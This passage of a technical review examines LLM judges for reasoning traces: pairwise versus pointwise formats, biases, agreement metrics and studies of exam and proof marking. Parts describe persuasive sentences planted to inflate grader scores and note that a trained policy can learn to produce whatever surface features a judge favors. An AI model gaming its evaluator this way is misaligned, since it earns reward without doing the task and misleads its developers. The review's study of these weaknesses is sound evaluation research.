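Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested pairwise and pointwise judging on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 response pairs. One response in each pair follows the instruction, and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the other lists applications in medicine, finance and several other fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two and chose the list for its breadth.

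Jeong and Park's team read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the weakness of the response the judge then chose. Similarly, some VAIR graders detected that a solution was shuffled but still gave it full marks.

Their remedy, PRePair, separates the analysis from the comparison:

1. The judge reads the instruction and one response, and writes an analysis without seeing the other response.
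2. It does the same for the other response.
3. It receives both analyses and picks a winner.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the right response. As a control, the judge also wrote two separate analyses with both responses in view.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Control | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
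| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The pairwise format made the three weakest judges less accurate than random guessing. For most judges, the control helped much less than PRePair, which suggests that hiding the other response matters more than writing a longer analysis. Jeong and colleagues report an average relative gain of 24.48% from PRePair. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, with a gain of 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3 for GPT-4o. The Llama figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives that judge 61.4% for plain pairwise judging, which would reduce its gain to 9 points and eliminate the difference between its pointwise and pairwise results.

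Plain pointwise scoring still did slightly better than PRePair with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and with fewer calls. PRePair takes an extra call to analyze each response, although a developer can reuse the analyses across comparisons. A GRPO group of eight traces needs eight analyses on top of the comparisons.

The result reversed on ordinary MT-Bench responses, where four of the judges matched human preferences 5 to 17 points more often when they compared responses than when they scored them. The kind of response seems to matter more here than the way of scoring. The MT-Bench scores were whole numbers, so they tied more often than the LLMBar scores, which averaged over the probabilities of the possible grades. But pairwise judging also did better by 4 to 12 points on a third set, RewardBench-Chat, where the scores used the same averaging as on LLMBar. PRePair lost about 3 points of the pairwise advantage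 on MT-Bench with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

Nobody has yet shown that PRePair works for lucky solutions. Its analysis stage puts the judge in the same position as the VAIR graders. If the judge finds nothing wrong when it analyses a trace with a missing step, the analysis can't help the comparison, and it might even make the judge less likely to notice the gap when it sees both traces.

### Ranking models by comparing their answers

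Surface features distort a ranking less when it combines thousands of comparisons. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K, the graduate-level science set GPQA Diamond and the factual quiz SimpleQA. The judges saw two models' answers to a question, without the answer key, and chose the one more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each of 10 to 27 models and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

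With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, where 1 means the same order. The exception was SimpleQA, where the judge itself answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly and 20% of the model pairs came out in the wrong order. Asking the same judge whether each answer was correct did worse, putting 38% of the pairs in the wrong order.

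The table shows the share of model pairs that each of the five judges ranked in the wrong order on SimpleQA. Except in the gpt-oss-20b row, the shares are converted from the published rank correlations.

| Judge | Its own accuracy | Wrong order, comparisons | Wrong order, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
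| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Pairwise comparison did better than direct grading for three of the four weak judges, though the difference was tiny for gpt-oss-120b. The exception was Gemma, which approved 91.3% of the attempted answers but still ranked the models well because its few rejections fell mostly on the least accurate ones. Phi-4's very poor ranking under direct grading makes comparison look better than it is. Phi-4 graded many refusals to answer as wrong, which pushed cautious models down the ranking, whereas the pairwise test left refusals out. Direct grading was clearly better for o3, which could answer most of the questions.

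So a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right may still tell which of two is more likely to be right. That fits the HIPPO results, where the weaker judges gained most from comparison. But the judge's preference doesn't always depend on correctness. In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. When they kept only those pairs, the more accurate model still tended to win, and the ranking was only moderately worse.

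Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, which is when a model doesn't stop after its final answer and repeats a phrase or starts on a new question. Weaker models do this more, so a judge that penalizes echo will rank models fairly well without checking any answers. To test whether echo changes verdicts, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs in which neither answer had any, and appended the question and answer three more times to one of the two. The judge, o3, preferred answer A 65% of the time without echo, 29% with echo in A, and 81% with echo in B.

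In the 108 pairs where only one answer was right, these two conditions differed by 7 points instead of 52, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Echo had little influence when correctness could settle the comparison, but often decided the result otherwise. Repetition is a fault in a response, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is right, which was the question in the prompt.

Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own family changed the rankings only a little. This is more reassuring for leaderboards, where such errors are spread over thousands of questions, than for training, where each verdict rewards one trace and the policy can learn to produce whatever feature the judge favors.

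### Pointwise scores move too

A pointwise judge sees no rival response that could distract it, but the wording of the response it grades can still affect the score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences, such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly," to mathematics solutions with planted errors. All 14 judges gave higher scores to some of the altered solutions. The effects were mostly small. The largest average increase for the four main judges was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, and some of the sentences lowered the score. In a pairwise test with one judge and 100 MATH problems, six of the seven kinds of persuasion also raised the flawed solution's win rate.

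An argument that bears on the answer influences judges more than empty filler does. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images, using single answers rather than pairs. Attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by about 13 points. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the answer 36% to 39% of the time once an explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler was added.

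Pointwise scores also depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the response. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a grade from a list is a multiple-choice question, so position bias can affect pointwise judges too. They gave six open judges a five-point rubric in ten orders, with each grade appearing equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias.

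They then ranked four responses to each prompt, once using scores from the usual order and once using scores averaged over the ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top choice still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of them, since averaging ten grades separates responses that are tied on a single whole-number grade.

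When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also matters, and it changed the average score on one criterion by up to 0.80 points out of 5. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the grades didn't help, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the position bias by about a third. Averaging over three to five random orders gave most of the available improvement in agreement with human scores.

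Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made similar changes and counted how many scores moved by any amount. Listing the grades from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and dataset. These figures aren't comparable with the 9% flip rate for scores on MT-Bench, because they include a response that goes from 4 to 5 even if its result against the same rival would stay the same.

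Li and Dou's team also added an example answer with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give the response a similar score. An example with full marks changed 35% to 49% of the scores, but generally brought them closer to those of human raters. A developer who uses a reference trace should therefore choose one that deserves full marks and label it that way.

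### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

The order of a rubric affects every response graded with that prompt. If it shifted all their scores equally, it would act like leniency in the additive model, and GRPO would remove it. But the top response can change with rubric order, so the shift isn't perfectly even. When only one of two responses has an assertive tone, comparing them doesn't remove the tone's effect.

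That alone doesn't make comparison worse than scoring, because subtracting one score from another also leaves the effect of tone in place. Rounding explains part of the difference. Suppose two responses deserve 5.1 and 4.9 out of 7, and rewriting the weaker one in a more assertive tone raises the judge's impression of it by 0.3. A pairwise judge picks the better response before the rewrite and the worse one after it. A pointwise judge that gives whole-number grades scores both responses 5 each time, so it avoids that mistake but also fails to identify the better response, which is the loss that Landesberg measured.

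Rounding can't explain the results on LLMBar, where the scores weren't whole numbers and still beat direct comparison. Seeing both responses together seems to have given surface features more weight. The judges' explanations are consistent with this, since they described the flaw but gave more weight to breadth or liveliness. Comparison therefore removes errors common to both responses but can enlarge errors caused by a visible difference between them.

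How far this applies to reasoning traces is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

| Study | What the judges read | What they had to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | General responses, a few with arithmetic | Overall quality or formatting rules |
| Jeong and colleagues | General responses | Following instructions, overall quality |
| Landesberg | General chat responses | Overall quality |
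| Remeli and Hardt | Answers to benchmark questions, many with reasoning | Correctness |
| Hwang and colleagues | Mathematics solutions with planted errors | Correctness |
| Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues | Chat responses, stories and summaries | Rubric criteria |
| Li and colleagues | General responses | Rubric criteria |

None of these studies tests whether a judge can tell sound steps from unsound ones when both answers are right. The echo experiment comes closest, and its result is a problem for the case for pairwise judging. Matching the answers should cancel outcome bias, but it also removes the evidence that kept o3 from deciding on repetition. If the sound solution for 16/64 is terse and the lucky one is fluent and confident, the judge has only the steps and the style to go on.

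A developer who matches traces on their answers should therefore try to match them on length and presentation too. Opponents written by the policy itself, like HIPPO's hinted traces, probably share much of the candidate's style. A polished reference from a stronger model shares less of that style, so a candidate could score better against it by imitating its tone without fixing any steps.

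## Agreement with human raters: how it is measured

Most controlled tests rely on flaws that researchers planted or rules that a program can check. Ordinary traces don't have their bad steps labeled, so researchers ask people to grade them and check how closely the judge's verdicts match those grades. The level of agreement depends heavily on the measure used, and a judge that looks only at the final answer can do well on most measures.

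### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of traces that get the same verdict from the judge and the rater. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a rater and a judge each approve or reject the reasoning in 100 traces:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Rater rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
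| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The judge and the human rater agreed on 90 of 100 traces, but the judge approved 8 of the 10 that the rater rejected. A judge that approved every trace would also have reached 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each side kept its overall approval rate but gave its verdicts independently. In the table, both would approve by chance with probability 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864 and both would reject with probability 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, so $p_e$ is 0.868. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or 0.24. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A judge that approved everything would also get 0.

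Kappa suits two raters and a few unordered categories, such as valid and invalid. Its value depends on how common each verdict is, so kappas from datasets with different shares of flawed traces aren't directly comparable.

### Splitting the results by answer

Kappa doesn't correct for outcome bias. For example, a careful rater might grade 100 traces, made up of the four kinds of solution from the 16/64 example, by their steps alone. One judge approves every trace with a right answer and rejects the rest. Another reads the steps but makes mistakes.

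| Kind of solution | Traces | Rater approves | Answer-only judge approves | Step-reading judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 | 48 | 48 | 42 |
| Lucky | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Slip | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed | 36 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each judge agrees with the rater on 84 traces, and their kappas are the same to two decimal places. They differ only when we separate the traces by answer:

| Traces | Answer-only: agreement | Answer-only: kappa | Step-reading: agreement | Step-reading: kappa |
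|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 84% | 0.68 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 60 with right answers | 80% | 0 | 85% | 0.57 |
| 40 with wrong answers | 90% | 0 | 82.5% | 0.27 |

Among the right answers, the answer-only judge approves everything and the rater approves 80%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa for this group is 0. The judge's overall kappa of 0.68 comes entirely from telling right answers from wrong ones, which an answer key can do without a judge. Studies of reasoning judges should therefore report agreement separately for traces with right and wrong answers.

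They should also give the counts behind each figure. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, warns that agreement within a narrow band of scores mostly reflects the band's lack of variation. Splitting traces by answer creates a milder form of this problem, because most traces with right answers deserve approval. The counts are easier to interpret. The answer-only judge caught none of the 12 lucky solutions, while the step-reading judge caught 9 and wrongly rejected 6 of the 48 sound ones.

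### Graded scores

Many studies that grade on a scale from 1 to 5 count scores within one point of each other as agreement, because the difference between a 4 and a 5 may be a matter of taste. This standard is generous, since two raters who pick grades at random meet it 52% of the time, and 78% of the time if they use only 3, 4 and 5. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, report the same 78% for GPT-4o-mini and human raters grading reasoning traces. The rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores shows that they weren't random, which the 78% alone couldn't establish.

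Krippendorff's alpha gives partial credit for near misses and still corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same trace and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Suppose two raters give five traces the scores 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 3 and 4, 4 and 4, and 5 and 5. Alpha is 0.53 if all mismatches count equally, but 0.90 if they count by squared distance. The ordinal version, which suits most grading scales, measures distance by rank.

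Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing grades. Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters but treats grades as unordered categories. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an evaluation of a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, kappa was lower than ordinal alpha because raters often split between adjacent scores.

Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. A judge that is always one point harsher than the rater has a Spearman correlation of 1 but no exact agreement. The measure is useful when only the order matters, as when a developer picks the best of several traces, but not when the developer keeps every trace above a pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation as a first step and then checks kappa.

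For training with GRPO, the correlation should be computed among traces for the same problem. A correlation across many problems can be high because judges and raters both give better grades on easy ones. The correlation should also be computed separately for traces with right and wrong answers. When the two are pooled, the answer-only judge's verdicts have a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the rater's, not far below the 0.73 in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, which also pools them.

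### Preferences and ties

When raters choose between two traces, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same trace as the rater. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for ties. Suppose a judge picks the rater's choice in 50 of 100 pairs, picks the other trace in 20 and declares a tie in 30. Its accuracy is 65% if a tie earns half a point, 71% if we drop the ties, and 50% if we count them as errors. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the half-point rule, under which guessing and always declaring a tie both score 50% on average.

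Researchers must also decide how to handle pairs on which human raters disagree. On MT-Bench, where several people had judged the same pairs, Wang, Zhang and Choi calculated accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the raters were unanimous. This makes the human labels less ambiguous but leaves out many close cases, so the accuracy may be higher than it would be on all pairs.

Pairs need to be split by whether their answers are right, just as single traces do. If the 100 traces in the example were all attempts at the same problem, and we left out pairs where the rater had no preference, the answer-only judge would have a pairwise accuracy of 84%. That figure would combine 97% accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer and 50% on pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong.

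### Putting both formats on one scale

An agreement figure for a pointwise judge and one for a pairwise judge usually answer different questions. Leniency, for example, affects exact agreement but not preferences. Here are a rater and two judges grading three traces:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Exact agreement | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 5 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Judge A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
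| Judge B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 83% |

Judge B looks better on exact agreement but worse on preferences. The two measures also have different chance levels, and a set of pairs may be easier or harder to judge than the individual traces in it.

To compare the formats fairly, a researcher can turn the pointwise scores into preferences. The pointwise judge grades both traces in a pair separately, the higher grade wins, and equal grades count as a tie. The pairwise judge sees the same pairs in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the result counts as a tie. The researcher then scores both judges against the same human preferences, using the same rule for ties. If the human raters saw the traces side by side, they did the same task as the pairwise judge, which may give that judge an advantage.

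How a grade is extracted from a judge's output can matter more than whether the judge scores responses separately or together. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared taking the model's most likely grade with averaging all the grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. On MT-Bench, without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.9% when it scored responses separately and 82.4% when it scored both in one prompt, using the most likely grade. With averaged grades, the figures were 81.5% and 81.2%. Averaging removed the 10.5-point advantage of scoring both together, probably in large part because it breaks ties between separate scores.

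### The raters

Any agreement figure should be compared with how well people agree with one another, often called the human ceiling. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), human raters on MT-Bench agreed 82.7% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.478. GPT-4's alpha with those raters was 0.396, which is not far below the human figure, though it looks poor on its own. In *Judge's Verdict*, by contrast, the human baseline was a kappa of 0.801. Pathak and colleagues had only one rater for each of their 500 traces, so their study can't provide a ceiling.

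A good judge can exceed the ceiling set by agreement between human raters. If two raters are each right about 90% of the time on valid/invalid verdicts and make independent errors, they agree 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with either of them 90% of the time. For the same reason, a judge's agreement with the majority of three raters isn't comparable with the agreement between two individuals, since a majority usually makes fewer errors. The ceiling also needs to be calculated separately for traces with right and wrong answers, because raters may agree mainly about those with wrong answers.

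Raters' expertise matters because their collective verdict is treated as the truth. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend experts where possible and otherwise highly trained crowd workers. If the budget covers only one expert, they suggest treating that expert's labels as correct and testing whether the judge or newly recruited non-experts match them better. Untrained raters can miss many flaws, as the online participants in the VAIR study did.

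Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or know which model wrote a trace. Whether they should see the answer key is less obvious. Pathak and colleagues gave it to both the raters and the judge, so some of the agreement may come from both checking the answer against the key. But raters without a key may miss errors on hard problems. A reasonable compromise is to have raters grade the steps without the key, then show it to them, let them revise, and keep both grades. Hiding the key is never fully effective for human raters or LLM judges, because a competent one can work out the answer.

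### How many traces

With 84 agreements on 100 traces, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.84 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} = 0.84 \pm 0.07$$

or roughly 77% to 91%. That may be precise enough for overall agreement, but the sample contains only 12 lucky solutions. The step-reading judge caught 9 of them, and an interval suited to small samples (the Wilson interval) runs from 47% to 91%. Narrowing this to about 10 points either way would take some 72 lucky solutions, which means 600 traces at the rate in the example. It's cheaper to oversample traces with right answers and suspicious reasoning, provided that the overall figures correct for this.

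Several scores from one trace aren't independent observations. Pathak and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of scores, four for each of 500 traces. The bootstrap accounts for this if the researcher resamples whole traces, or whole problems when each has several traces, and recalculates the measure each time. *M-GATE* uses 5,000 such resamples over items.

### Can a judge replace a rater?

No fixed level of kappa or accuracy shows that a judge is good enough to replace a person. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues directly checks whether a judge can do so. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 labeled items.

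1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each trace, check whether the judge or the excluded rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts in favor of both.
3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of traces on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
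5. Repeat for each rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. It is largest for experts because they cost the most. The allowance means a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

This allowance is large enough for a judge that ignores the reasoning to pass. Suppose three experts label 500 traces in the same proportions as the earlier example and agree on every one. Each expert always matches the others, so $\rho^h$ is 1, while the answer-only judge matches them on 84% of traces, so $\rho^f$ is 0.84. With 500 traces, the gap of 0.16 is below 0.2 by a statistically significant margin for all three experts, so the judge passes even though it approves every lucky solution. On only the traces with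 right answers, the gap is 0.20 and the judge fails.

Skewed grades cause a similar problem. In one set of news summaries, human raters gave 89% top marks for consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly top marks and passed on that criterion, although its scores across all criteria correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare grades more weight.

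*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that doesn't need the same raters for every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%, so the allowance shrinks as raters agree more closely. With the three unanimous experts, the allowance is zero and the answer-only judge fails.

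About 100 items were often enough. Judges passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge answering at random began to pass when alpha was below 0.1.

### Outcome bias in people

Psychologists documented outcome bias in people long before anyone used language models as judges. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Students who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

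In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision. Even among people who said the outcome shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64.

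A patient can die after a sensible decision, but in mathematics a wrong answer means the solution contains a mistake. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence when it reveals something the evaluator couldn't otherwise know. But a rater who has checked every step of a trace has no reason to raise the grade just because the answer is right.

If raters do so anyway, the wrong judge scores higher on agreement. Suppose the raters in the 100-trace example approve 6 of the 12 lucky solutions and reject all 4 slips. The answer-only judge then agrees with them on 94 traces, while a perfect step-by-step judge agrees on only 90. Adding raters won't help if they share the bias, and a high human ceiling would only make the misleading result look more trustworthy. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels.

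Researchers can check whether human raters notice flawed reasoning by including some solutions that reach the right answer through reasoning with known flaws, without telling the raters which ones they are. If the raters miss many of the flaws, their agreement with a judge is weak evidence that the judge can assess reasoning.

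## Agreement with human raters: what the studies found

Exam marking is a strict test of an LLM judge because a marking scheme fixes how many points each step earns. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to mark 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams. The best model matched the expert's mark on only 38% of the answers. A second human marker, who marked 50 of the answers blind, matched the expert on 82% of those.

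### Marking students' exam answers

The exams covered trigonometric functions, sequences, derivatives and conic sections. Mao and colleagues transcribed and translated the handwritten answers, checked the text against the scans, and kept 16 answers to each of 14 problems. An expert gave each answer a total score and marked its steps. The judges worked pointwise, using a reference solution that listed the cumulative points earned by each step. They had to write out their reasoning before giving a score.

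For comparison, the team had small open models play the role of a student and write another 224 solutions to the same problems. Experts marked these the same way.

| Judge | Same mark, students | Same mark, models | Off by 2 points or more, students | Off by 2 points or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
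| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Each published example is worth 14 points, and a substantial step in the marking scheme is usually worth two. The second human marker was never off by two points or more. The judges' typical error on students' answers, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error, was 1.6 to 2.8 points, compared with 0.4 for the second marker.

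In one example, a student gives the correct area of a triangle but doesn't show why its three sides are equal. The expert awarded 9 of 14 points, while Gemini 3 Pro awarded all 14, with the justification that mentioning the law of cosines implied the missing algebra. DeepSeek R1 excused the solution to Henry's bike trip in the VAIR tests in a similar way.

In another case, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x in the second line and then analysed the wrong function. Gemini flagged the mistake and the coincidence that the wrong function had the right minimum, but it deducted far fewer points than the expert, awarding 11 where the expert awarded 2.

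### Why the judges did worse on students' answers

Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and surprising mistakes than models do. They converted the passages that had lost marks into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and found that the models' errors clustered more tightly. The average distance to the nearest neighbors was 0.114 for models and 0.176 for students.

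Some of that difference comes from how the team built the comparison set. A few models, each sampled several times, wrote the 16 synthetic solutions to each problem, and repeated samples from one model tend to make similar errors. When the team left out the solutions by Qwen models, the models' errors were 15% closer together than the students', down from 35%.

The team also measured how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could predict the next step in a flawed passage. For each step, they took the highest probability the model gave to any token in it. This averaged 0.11 for steps written by students and 0.33 for steps written by models. To rule out style as the cause of the gap, they had a model rewrite the students' steps in textbook form without changing the content, and the students' average fell to 0.06.

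That result counts against the measure as much as against style. If the rewriting didn't change the logic, a measure of how surprising the logic is should have stayed about the same. Perplexity, a related measure, was almost 16 times as high for the rewritten steps as for the originals under Llama 3.1 8B. Both measures evidently depend on wording. The analysis also compares students with models as two groups. It would be more convincing to show that, among the students' answers, the judges made their worst mistakes on the most surprising ones.

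Differences in marking policy may explain more. The team classified the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more:

| Source of the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much to deduct for a mistake and the work that follows from it | 26 |
| Gaps in the logic, such as an unchecked condition | 20 |
| Skipped steps and non-standard presentation | 18 |

The judge's prompt encouraged some of this leniency by telling the judge to focus on understanding rather than formatting and to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. The experts deducted marks for steps that the student hadn't written down. The models that played the students had instructions to show clear reasoning and all necessary calculations, so their solutions probably contained fewer omissions for the judge and the expert to disagree about.

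Mao and colleagues tried three other prompts, none of which told the judge to be strict about missing work. One asked it to continue an unclear answer in the student's direction and choose the most charitable interpretation. Exact agreement stayed between 35% and 39%. Showing the judge two marked answers to the same problem, which should convey the expert's standards, raised Gemini's exact agreement only from 37.7% to 38.3%. So the marking policy explains at most part of the disagreement, unless two examples are too few to convey it.

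We also don't know whether the models' solutions are easier to mark than the students'. The second human marker saw only students' answers, so we can't tell how often two humans would agree on the models' solutions. The results on model-written solutions are the relevant ones for training, since a policy's traces are also written by a model. Even on these, the best judge's mark differed from the expert's about a third of the time.

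### Raters who know the answer

Agreement looks better in Pathak and colleagues' study of model-written traces (78% within one point and a rank correlation of 0.73), but the standard is looser. Ten annotators each rated 50 traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, without seeing the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

The annotators and the judge both had the answer key, so both could have based their scores on whether the answer was right. The nine models in the study answered about 57% of questions correctly on average, so the sample probably contained many right and many wrong answers. If the annotators' ratings and the judge's scores each correlated at 0.85 with correctness and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which is almost the published figure. If each correlated with correctness at 0.7, correctness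 would account for a correlation of only 0.49, and the rest would have to come from the reasoning or the presentation.

The judge's scores depended on more than whether the answer was correct. Phi-4-Reasoning often reached a right answer and then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce answer" for thousands of characters, and GPT-4o-mini gave such traces 1 or 2 for coherence. It also gave a faithfulness score of 2 to a physics trace that named the correct option without deriving it. But that trace had the same repetition, which is far easier to notice than one missing step in otherwise tidy work.

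Pathak and colleagues could settle this question with their existing data by calculating the correlation separately for traces with right and wrong answers. The study supports using GPT-4o-mini to grade traces when an answer key is available, but it provides little evidence about how the judge would perform without one, or whether it can tell a sound solution from one that reached the right answer by luck.

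### Proofs graded by experts

Proofs remove most of this shortcut because the judge has to grade the argument itself, though some olympiad problems ask for a value as well as a proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects model-written proofs that people have marked correct or incorrect. On 292 of them, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority of five verdicts.

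Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. If GPT-5 passed proofs at the same rate as the human graders, its kappa was about 0.77. Two people who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, but that figure covers every proof in the corpus with two grades, and the 292 may have been easier or harder. GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the data don't show whether it agreed with the human graders more or less often than they agreed with each other.

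In a further comparison, three of the four judges were less accurate when grading their own proofs than when grading those of other models; Qwen3-235B was the exception. A model that leaves a gap in a proof may well miss the same gap when grading it. The same problem is likely when a policy is used to grade its own output.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best open-weight judges matched frontier models on pass/fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost, although the leading judge changed from one sample or benchmark to another. Requiring a unanimous vote to pass a proof let fewer bad proofs through than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones.

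The highest published figures measure agreement on models' average grades, not on the grades of individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the olympiad benchmark IMO-Bench, compares average grades from its automatic grader and human experts for 14 models, and reports correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. Averaging can cancel much of the error in individual grades. If a grader is typically off by 2 points on a single proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs will be off by only about 0.4.

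Such a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof. The paper recommends using it alongside human graders when individual grades matter, as they do when the grades serve as a training reward. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), on low-cost methods for competition mathematics, warns that this grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. However, in that paper's own blind check, medalists and mathematicians graded one full run from each of two Gemini models, and their grades agreed closely with the grader's.

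Human graders also agree less as the mathematics gets harder. *IMProofBench* (2025) uses research-level problems and grades overall progress from 0 to 3. In 144 comparisons between two human graders, they gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Random grades would match exactly 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time. A judge that matched one such grader exactly on 60% of proofs would be doing about as well as a second expert, even though 60% is low compared with the figures for school exams.

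### Scoring proofs or comparing them

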